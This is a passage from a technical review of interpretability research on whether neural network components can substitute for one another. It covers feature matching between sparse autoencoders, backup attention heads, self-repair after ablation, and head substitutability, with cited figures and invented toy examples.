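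The output test also gave different results on two halves of the original images for 28 to 46 pairs per setting, so some of the layer rule's apparent mistakes are probably borderline cases. Li found one clear mistake, in which the later layers magnified a tolerable difference into one that was too large. On a third set of images, this pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451. The second change in the output was only 7% to 9% larger than the first, so the two must have pointed in different directions. The output error implies a cosine of about 0.79 between them.

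At layer 6, the layer rule took about 0.01 seconds per pair, and the output test took about 1.08 seconds. Li recommends the layer rule for screening pairs and the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

### Equal effects are not yet a replacement

Li deleted a feature and its match in separate runs but never substituted the match for the deleted feature. If the later layers were linear, that substitution would leave the output off by exactly the difference between the two measured changes. Measured by squared distance, the match would then recover a share of the damage equal to 1 minus the output error, which is at least 0.75 for every pair that passed. Because the later layers aren't linear, the actual share could be higher or lower.

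The two autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model, so a feature and its match are not two separate parts of that model. If deleting either has the same effect, both probably describe the same thing in the layer. A researcher can then transfer an edit from one autoencoder to the other, but the matching effects don't show that the model has a spare component that could take over.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes stitching, a method that builds one reconstruction of a layer using some features from each of two autoencoders. The features need no conversion because both sets of directions belong to the same layer. Features from different layers are harder to exchange, though they can at least be present in the running model at the same time.

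### Replacing features with matches from another layer

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced an early method for matching features between layers. It pairs features one-to-one using the autoencoders' weights, without any text. The paper's autoencoders keep a feature at zero until it exceeds a threshold, and these thresholds tend to rise with the size of the model's activations. The method therefore multiplies each feature's direction by its threshold before matching and rescales the feature's strength to compensate. This leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, but the comparison now accounts for scale, which cosine similarity ignores.

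A language model judged that almost none of the matched features in Gemma 2's earliest layers had the same meaning. Matching improved after layer 10. From there, similarity declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers.

They also tested the matches in the running model. They encoded the activations at one layer, assigned each feature's strength to its match in the next layer, and rebuilt the activations with the next layer's autoencoder. This replaces all the features at once and skips the computation between the two layers. When they did this at layer 10 or later, the model's predictions became only slightly worse.

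However, the matching may contribute little to these results. When Balagansky and colleagues passed on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching any features, it worked as well as matching in the later layers and better in the early ones. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so skipping one often does little harm. The experiment shows that matching does little further damage, but not that any particular feature can replace its match.

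Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare features by the contexts in which they are active rather than by the directions they add. For each feature, they collect the 500 tokens on which it is strongest and record the model's activations on those tokens at the target layer. They weight each token by the feature's strength, then use optimal transport to measure how far one feature's weights must move to match the other's.

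Transport cost can distinguish features that have the same average. Suppose one feature has half its weight at 0 and half at 10, while another has all its weight at 5. Both average 5, but turning one into the other means moving all the weight a distance of 5, so the transport cost is 5. In practice, matching by transport cost did not always beat matching by averages. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 58.6% of the transport matches between neighbouring layers to be similar, against 55.2% with averages, but from layer 12 to layer 25 averages did better, with 39.6% against 33.6%. Both methods ignore the direction a feature adds, and therefore its effect on later layers.

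Cao and colleagues explicitly reason that if a similarity match between two features is correct, the source feature can replace the target feature. To test this, they sampled 100 matched pairs and replaced the target features with their matches in the target autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer. They gave the model this altered reconstruction instead of its own activations, then measured the model's prediction error, or loss, in nats, and how much of the original activations' variance the reconstruction explained.

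| Model | Target layer | Source layer | Matches judged similar | Loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 5 | 68.2% | 3.775 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 5 | 23.2% | 3.806 | 0.913 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 17.2% | 3.828 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 12 | 58.6% | 2.7478 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 12 | 33.6% | 2.7481 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0 | 34.8% | 2.7487 | 0.909 |

The effect of distance is clearest when comparing rows with the same target layer, because autoencoders at different layers differ in quality. For layer 11 of GPT-2, taking matches from layer 0 instead of layer 5 raised the loss by 0.022 nats. For layer 25 of Gemma, taking them from layer 0 instead of layer 12 raised it by only 0.0006 nats.

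The small losses are weak evidence that the matches can stand in for the original features. Cao and colleagues don't report the loss for the same reconstruction with its original features, or with the target features deleted, so we can't calculate what share of the loss the matches recover or rule out that a useless replacement would have done as well. They also don't say whether the replacement uses the match's strength, its direction or both.

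Results from competing methods strengthen this doubt. When features in layers 12 and 13 of Gemma were matched by decoder cosine, only 20.4% of the pairs had similar meanings. The experimenters' own method produced nearly three times as many similar pairs but did not improve the model's predictions. Its loss was marginally higher, at 2.74784 against 2.74774. The choice of match did matter in GPT-2. Replacing features of layer 11 with features of layer 5 gave a loss of 3.955 when a gradient method chose the replacements, compared with 3.806 when the experimenters' method did.

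### Grouping matched features automatically

Cao and colleagues also use their distance to build supernodes, groups of features that researchers otherwise assemble by hand to make a circuit readable. They describe each feature by the model's activations at all layers on the tokens where the feature is strongest. They then calculate the distance between every pair of features in a circuit and merge the closest ones step by step.

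In the evaluation, a language model described some members of a supernode, then tried to pick out other members from an equal mix of members and outsiders, where guessing would score about 50%. For circuits of 50 features in Gemma, the language model was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% to 58.2% for groups made by other methods. For circuits of 200 features, it scored 64.0% for Gemma and 73.7% for GPT-2.

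The groups therefore have some shared meaning, but this test does not intervene on the model. Cao and colleagues go further when they look for groups that recur across circuits, hypothesising that features which often fall into the same supernode have the same functional role. Their examples include a group that detects opening brackets and another that recognises increasing sequences, such as "02" followed by "03". The features' responses make these descriptions plausible, but whether one member could replace another depends on what each adds to the model, which the distance does not measure.

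### Features that match neurons

A learned feature can also match a part the model already has, such as a single neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are networks that replace an MLP block and have only a few features active at a time. They found many features that closely resemble single neurons, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the direction the feature responds to and the direction it adds. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of a transcoder's features, depending on the model's size, but 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations.

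The model's neurons help explain which features reappear when a researcher retrains a transcoder with a new seed. The neurons stay the same in every run, so they give training a fixed target. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those resembled neurons. But in a transcoder with a million features, fewer than half of the 22,000 repeated features resembled neurons.

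Most of this evidence concerns similarity of weights and activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski also provide evidence about function, though only for tiny changes in input, by comparing how the transcoder and the original MLP would respond to them. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two sets of responses had a similarity of about 0.3. The features that resemble neurons reached about the same value by themselves, while the remaining features reached only 0.05.

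In Llama-3.1-8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the features that resemble a known set of neurons for addition, and accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. This shows that the features contribute to addition, but it doesn't show that a feature could replace its neuron. They acknowledge that they tested the transcoders' faithfulness only for tiny changes, not for larger interventions. Some replacements also seem likely to fail because, in the layer of Gemma 3 4B they examined most closely, a feature was typically active only about a third as often as the neuron it resembled. Replacing the neuron with the feature would remove many of the neuron's responses, and the damage would depend on whether later layers use them.

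## When part of a circuit is removed, can other parts do its work?

Matching features and equal effects don't show whether one component can make up for the loss of another. A more direct test is to intervene on part of a circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from Goodfire, an interpretability research company. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

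The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether a different group could have produced the same change. Yavuz investigated this in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

### Separate sets of neurons that flip the same answer

Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. For each question that a model answered correctly and with enough confidence, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The margin is the model's score for the right answer (Scar) minus its score for the intermediate answer (Simba). The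 answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

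If patching either of two subsets flips the answer, as in the last row, that is evidence that neither subset covers for the other. When the experimenter patches subset A, subset B is still intact, yet the model stops preferring "Scar". If B could make up for A without help, the model would still prefer "Scar". The two subsets are interchangeable for an experimenter who only wants to flip the answer, because patching either one is enough.

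Whether a group contains separate subsets that can each flip the answer also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. With the same neurons but a margin of 6.5, it takes seven to flip the answer, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap.

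Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among the questions that the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had separate flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the general trend.

Two subsets can also flip the margin in different ways. In this invented example, patching A lowers the score of "Scar", while patching B raises the score of "Simba".

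| | "Scar" | "Simba" | "Mufasa" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| A patched | 6 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| B patched | 10 | 11 | 8 | −1 |

The margins are equal, but the model would answer "Mufasa" in one case and "Simba" in the other. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their margins and didn't check which answers they produced. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons. All of them produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

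Much of the effect also comes from losing the 12 neurons' usual values. Patching them with activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model. Activations from the matching first step lowered it by 152% to 189%, so the matching information adds a good deal.

### Neurons that a constant could replace

Yavuz's other experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The same neurons also mattered for reworded questions and for new ones. In eight of the ten questions, there were separate subsets of these neurons that each reduced the margin at least half as much as the full group when set to zero.

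Yet replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model relies on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it contains information about any particular city.

A fixed number could therefore replace each of these neurons on these questions. This is a trivial kind of substitutability, and neither zeroing the neurons nor comparing them with random neurons reveals it. Distinguishing a neuron that supplies the answer from one that supplies a constant the answer depends on requires replacing the neuron's value with its value from another question.

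### Several circuits for one behaviour

Yavuz studied subsets of a group chosen in advance. In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they enumerated the circuits and tested whether each could compute XOR without the rest of the network.

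Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. For instance, XOR can be built as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, they found that more than one algorithm matched the network's behaviour under intervention, and that the same algorithm could match several sets of neurons.

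These results show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They are weaker evidence that one part of a model can replace another, because two circuits that both pass perfectly might share every neuron but one. The less two such circuits overlap, the stronger the evidence for substitution.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with as little overlap as possible. (This is not the Chen group that defined the recovered share.) Their main task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They looked for sets of connections, or edges, that let GPT-2 choose the right name with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

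The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, out of more than 32,000. Both chose the right name every time, although they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Over 20 runs of the search, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task need not have one privileged mechanism, and that several can be active in the intact model at the same time.

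Each circuit can perform the task alone, but another measurement suggests that neither can take over when the other is deleted from the full model. Deleting only the first circuit's edges reduced accuracy to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Deleting only the second circuit's edges left 1,062 of the first circuit's edges, and accuracy was 45.8%. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, which both deletions removed, or perhaps the remaining edges outside the surviving circuit interfere with it. The search also favoured circuits whose deletion breaks the task, so this failure is partly a product of the method.

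The low overlap depends on how much of the output a circuit has to reproduce. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Two circuits that favour the same name may still give other words very different probabilities.

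Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit of only three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) and the output. In the full model, this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, it receives information about what to copy but none about where to attend. It probably spreads its attention evenly, and so suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a cruder method than the full model uses.

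Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two cut it to about 31%. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the edges are successive links in one path, so they can't be copies of one another, and something other than the remaining two edges must compensate for a missing one. It is also puzzling that accuracy drops only after a second deletion, since one deletion should already disable a simple chain.

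They argue on theoretical grounds that whole circuits can be equivalent even if their parts are not. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a score, the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} both contribute 5, although no edge in one pair equals an edge in the other. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that some are bound to have nearly equal totals, and the small differences don't change the model's answer if it scores the right answer clearly above the alternatives.

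### When joint damage is less than the sum

Another way to look for redundancy is to compare the damage from deleting two components together with the damage from deleting each separately. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Its tokens stand for genes instead of words. Kendiukhov ablated sparse-autoencoder features and measured the changes in features of a later layer. For three features, the redundancy ratio is

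R = |joint effect| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

A ratio of 1 means that the effects add up. The median ratio was 0.74 for pairs of features associated with the same biological process, and the average was 0.59 for triplets. Deleting the third feature after the other two added very little to the effect. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, with each feature carrying much the same information.

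However, several arrangements of components can produce a low ratio, and backups for one another are not among them. The effects below are invented.

| Arrangement of A and B | Effect of deleting A | Effect of deleting B | Effect of deleting both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They act independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A acts only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The output needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
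| They push in opposite directions | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Each largely covers for the other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |

If two components can each do the other's work, deleting either one does little harm and deleting both does a lot, so the ratio is above 1. In Geneformer, the joint effect of three features exceeded the sum of their separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases, which is evidence against these features doing each other's work. A logical gate that needs several features at once would lower the ratio (third row), so this figure doesn't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model has no such gates.

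The second row is a serious possibility because each triplet had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, and the earlier ones may have acted partly through the later ones. There were only eight triplets. The one that combined different biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average for the others, so a low ratio doesn't seem to depend on a shared function. The experiment shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that any feature could do another's work.

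### Backup heads

The same task about Mary and John provides a clear case where removing parts together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small performs the task with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others steer attention away from "John". "Name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

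When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2's name movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name. They called these heads backup name movers. This resembles the toy network in which deleting either of two units leaves the output unchanged, except that GPT-2's backup heads become more active after the ablation.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads compensate for removed heads. In the intact model, the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing the three main name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

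They also tested whether the backups' response preserved the margin. They removed the main heads again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, and the margin fell by 0.57 more than before. The total loss without the backups' response was 0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85, so the response recovered about 67% of that loss (1 − 0.28/0.85).

This is much better evidence of substitution than similar activity or equal importance, because the model compensates as it runs, without any adjustment by the experimenter. But the result shows only that eight heads together made up for most of the effect of removing three, on one kind of sentence, as measured by the scores of two names. It doesn't show that any one backup could replace any one name mover, or that the name movers could do whatever else the backups do.

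### Early explanations of self-repair

A year after the discovery of the backup heads, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported a similar response in a seven-billion-parameter language model in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave the model factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that score. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts any later layers that use the missing output.

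In the examples studied in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. This repair, which the paper calls the Hydra effect, was only partial. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it had never been trained to work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues point out that the later attention layer might only restore the answer's score, or might also supply information that other layers had been getting from the ablated layer. It would fully replace the ablated layer only in the second case, and they say that telling the two cases apart would take more detailed experiments with several ablations.

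Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the causes of self-repair. According to the summary in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), they traced it partly to normalisation and partly to a few "anti-erasure" neurons, which counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They found the process noisy and thought it unlikely to have a single explanation.

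Normalisation can offset part of the effect of deleting a component without any other component taking over its work. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's score, other components add 2, and the size is 10, so the final score is 5/10 = 0.5. Deleting the head would leave 2/10 = 0.2 if the size stayed the same. If the size falls to 8, the score is 2/8 = 0.25. The other components appear to contribute more, although their outputs haven't changed.

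### Searching for hidden backups

A backup that is inactive in the intact model is hard to find, because deleting it does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement of the individual component in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice:

score(u) = effect of deleting u after removing the main set − effect of deleting u from the intact model

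If deleting a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.9 after the main heads are removed, its score is the difference, 0.8. If deleting it changes the output by 0.9 both times, its score is 0. The method measures each effect as the average squared change in the model's scores for all possible next words, giving likely words more weight.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small by giving it the three main name movers and checking whether it ranked the eight known backups above the other heads. Its AUC was 0.941, while the best of the usual methods for the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC dropped to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC for the name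 movers from 0.941 to 0.983, which shows that rescaling doesn't create the signal in this case.

They then asked whether the heads they found could complete a circuit. They call a circuit incomplete if it responds differently from the full model when they remove the main heads. If the full model's margin falls by 0.3 and the circuit's falls by 0.8, the incompleteness is 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding eight heads to the primary circuit.

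| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit, including the known backups | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit plus the top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight with the largest effect after removal | 0.18 |

Conditional co-ablation halves the incompleteness, but a simpler method reduces it more by selecting the heads that matter most after the main heads are gone, whether or not they mattered before. Gong and colleagues argue that matching one number isn't enough, and that the chosen heads should also behave like the known backups when removed. Deleting the main heads and the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation gave a margin 0.99 away from the margin after deleting the main heads and the known backups. The distance was 1.71 for the simpler method and 1.24 for random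 heads. They call their match close, but 0.99 is large beside the original margin of 2.57 and not far from the random result. The match was better for the probabilities of all possible next words, where the KL divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.46 for the simpler method and 0.47 for random heads.

More convincing evidence comes from removing the main heads and then holding the heads selected by conditional co-ablation at the outputs they had in the intact model. This lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.03 for the simpler method's heads and an average of 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads' response to the removal therefore helps to preserve the behaviour.

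The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of attention head, conditional co-ablation's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did. They also beat the next heads of the same type, a stronger comparison, in five of the eight.

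A head can also score highly without being a backup. The method squares the change in the output and so ignores its direction, which means that a head that pushes more strongly towards the wrong answer after the removal would score highly too. The score is best used to find candidates, which an experimenter then has to test.

### Repair, or the release of a counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that much apparent self-repair happens without any component switching on. Some components, which they call counterweights, constantly oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. When an experimenter weakens the signal, they oppose it less, so the behaviour survives better than expected.

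To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four language models judged statements as true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the judgement. If a core neuron's activation is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Writing the value v into the neuron then gives a dose of

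λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of 1 keeps the neuron's own value of 6, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value, 2.

| Value written into the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value (6 or 2) | 1 | 1 |
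| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's value (2 or 6) | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero doubles its signal instead of removing it, and on the true statement also reverses it. Replacing the neuron's value with an average works better but is still imperfect, because the midpoint differs from pair to pair. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, average values fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the sentence pairs. An experimenter who uses a standard ablation therefore doesn't control how much the signal changes.

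Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a later component, r, roughly follows a straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

contribution of r = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core, and it is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later components tested in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has a slope of about −1.16. The fitted line puts its contribution to the right judgement at about −2.95 in the intact model and about −1.79, its own value, when the core's signal is neutral. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a gain of 1.16 and might describe the neuron as compensating, although it still opposes the right answer.

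Whether a component can substitute for the core depends on its own value, which is what it contributes when the core supplies no signal. The own value was negative in all four of Ahmad and colleagues' main example neurons, one from each model. These neurons reduce the damage from removing the core, but they can't replace it because they don't supply the right answer themselves.

The case is less clear for the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already present in the intact model. But the steepest slope by far was −0.886, for head 10.7, which suppresses names. The steepest slope for a backup head was −0.127.

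A negative slope can mean either that a counterweight opposes the right name less when the core is neutral or that a backup supports it more. For example, a head with an own value of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 when the core is neutral. It fits their definition of a counterweight, even though it supports the right name, and more so when the name movers fail. The measurements by Gong and colleagues suggest that the backups, taken together, behave this way. Their direct contribution to the right name was positive before the removal and about three times as large afterwards.

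The two studies are compatible on this point. The backups were already partly active, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, which fits a gradual coupling better than a switch. The dose experiments also show that a component's gain after an ablation doesn't by itself mean it has taken over the removed part's work.

The straight line is an approximation. It predicted responses reasonably well at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, but a slightly curved line did better, and the responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Two of the documented backup heads showed no measurable response to the altered name movers, but the experiment altered only two of the three name movers,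 so those heads might still respond when all three are missing.

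## What happens when attention heads or layers are actually replaced or exchanged?

The backup heads in GPT-2 compensate as a group, so they don't show whether any one head can replace another. Testing that requires choosing both the component to remove and its replacement. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the recovered share, tested pairs of attention heads by deleting one head and rescaling the other to repair as much of the damage as possible. They call the relation they measured Conditional Functional Substitutability, "conditional" because it can change from one input to the next.

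### Do similar heads make good substitutes?

In an image classifier with 12 layers, Chen and colleagues took six heads from each layer and tried five substitutes for each head. Testing each head on 12 images gave 864 cases. They ranked the five substitutes by recovered share, ranked them again by six measures that take less compute, and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with the recovered share |
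|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.239 |
| Similarity of attention maps | 0.018 |
| Cosine similarity of contributions | 0.009 |
| Closeness of contributions | 0.000 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | −0.005 |
| Size of contributions | −0.013 |

Taylor importance uses a gradient to estimate how much the model's error would change if a head's output were slightly stronger or weaker. It predicted substitution better than any measure of similarity, even though it doesn't compare the two heads. This may be because rescaling an influential head can move the output further and so repair more damage.

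All the other correlations are within 0.02 of zero, so similarity didn't predict which of the five heads would be the best substitute. Similarity must matter when two heads make exactly the same contribution, because doubling one always makes up for removing the other. But if no two heads in a layer are nearly duplicates, this experiment can't show how well a near duplicate would work. Twelve images are also a small sample, even with many pairs of heads to test.

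The best of the five candidates recovered an average share of 0.370. This is an upper limit, because Chen and colleagues picked the best candidate after measuring all five. Candidates chosen at random, by closeness, by Taylor importance or once for all images recovered between 0.199 and 0.259, with their strength also tuned for each image. Tuning the strength had an even larger effect than the choice of head. A substitute fixed in advance recovered an average share of 0.219 when the experimenters tuned its strength, but only 0.0015 when they didn't.

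The average share also doesn't show how the repairs were distributed. Deletion caused average damage of 0.0115 nats, which the best substitute reduced by 67%, to 0.0038 nats. This reduction is well above the average share of 0.370, so the substitutes must have repaired a larger share of the damage where deletion did more harm. However, even without a substitute, the average damage was far below the 0.05 nats that Garcia allows for a "strongly similar" pair of layers.

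### A different substitute for each image

Chen and colleagues then used 32 images to check whether each head had a regular substitute. For the median head, the most frequent winner among the five candidates came first on only 31% of the images. They don't give a baseline, but if the winner on each image were random, the most frequent one would still come first on about 29% of the images, on average. The observed figure is barely higher, so almost no head had a regular substitute.

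One head may be another's best substitute for one image but not for the next. Between different images, the best substitute stayed the same in 17% of cases, about what one would expect from random choices among five candidates. It stayed the same in 83% of cases after a mild change to an image's colours and in 50% after a horizontal flip, so noisy measurements alone don't explain the changes between images.

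The result also depended on which head replaced the other, though usually not by much. The median gap between the shares of damage recovered in the two directions was 0.08. In 3.9% of pairs, one head recovered more than a tenth of the damage from deleting the other, while the reverse substitution recovered nothing.

### Why separate repairs may not combine

Attention heads in larger models tend to have better substitutes. When Chen and colleagues considered every head in a layer as a possible substitute, the best one recovered an average share of 0.34 in the smallest of four vision models and 0.60 in the largest. In the Qwen2.5 language models, the share rose from 0.27 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion. Part of the rise comes from having more heads to choose from. With only two candidates for each head, the average shares in the four vision models were 0.34, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.37,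 from smallest to largest.

In the final layer of the largest vision model, about 35% of the heads were enough to provide every other head with a substitute that undid at least half of the damage from deleting that head. Chen and colleagues tested each of these repairs with all the other heads in place, so the result doesn't show that an engineer could delete the remaining 65% together. Several of those heads may rely on the same substitute.

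Suppose three heads have strengths a = b = c = 1, and later layers compute y = a + b + min(c, 2), so increasing c beyond 2 does not change y.

| Intervention | y | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | – |
| Delete a and double c | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Delete b and double c | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Delete a and b, and double c | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.5 |
| Delete a and b, and triple c | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.5 |

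Head c can replace either of the other two heads, but not both. In a simpler case, two heads can each replace the other, so an engineer can delete either one but not both.

Chen and colleagues therefore also deleted several heads at once, this time without rescaling the rest. For each of 448 images, they tried every way of keeping three, six or nine heads in the final 12-head layer of a vision model. The table compares the best set for each image with the set selected by Taylor importance.

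| Heads kept | Damage in nats, best set | Damage in nats, Taylor importance | Same prediction as intact model, best set | Same prediction, Taylor importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

For nearly every image, some set of three heads could preserve the prediction, but the set could differ between images. Finding each set also required comparing every option with the intact model's output, so the result is an upper limit on how much of this layer can be deleted without retraining.

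Good substitutes are useful only if we can predict them before trying them. In another vision model, substitutes chosen by predictors trained on the model's activations recovered shares of 0.220 to 0.225, slightly worse than those chosen by Taylor importance (0.232) and well below the best possible choice (0.323). A predictor that also used gradients from later layers reached 0.264, which fits the idea that substitution depends on what later layers do with a head's output.

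Choosing whole sets of heads worked better. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to choose which heads to keep for each image, based partly on predicted substitutability, and its choices did 43% to 49% less damage than choosing by Taylor importance. Training the network on the results of joint deletions as well as on pairs reduced the damage further, from 0.0087 to 0.0070 nats with nine heads kept. The pairwise scores evidently did not capture all the interactions between deletions.

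### Replacing attention patterns with programs

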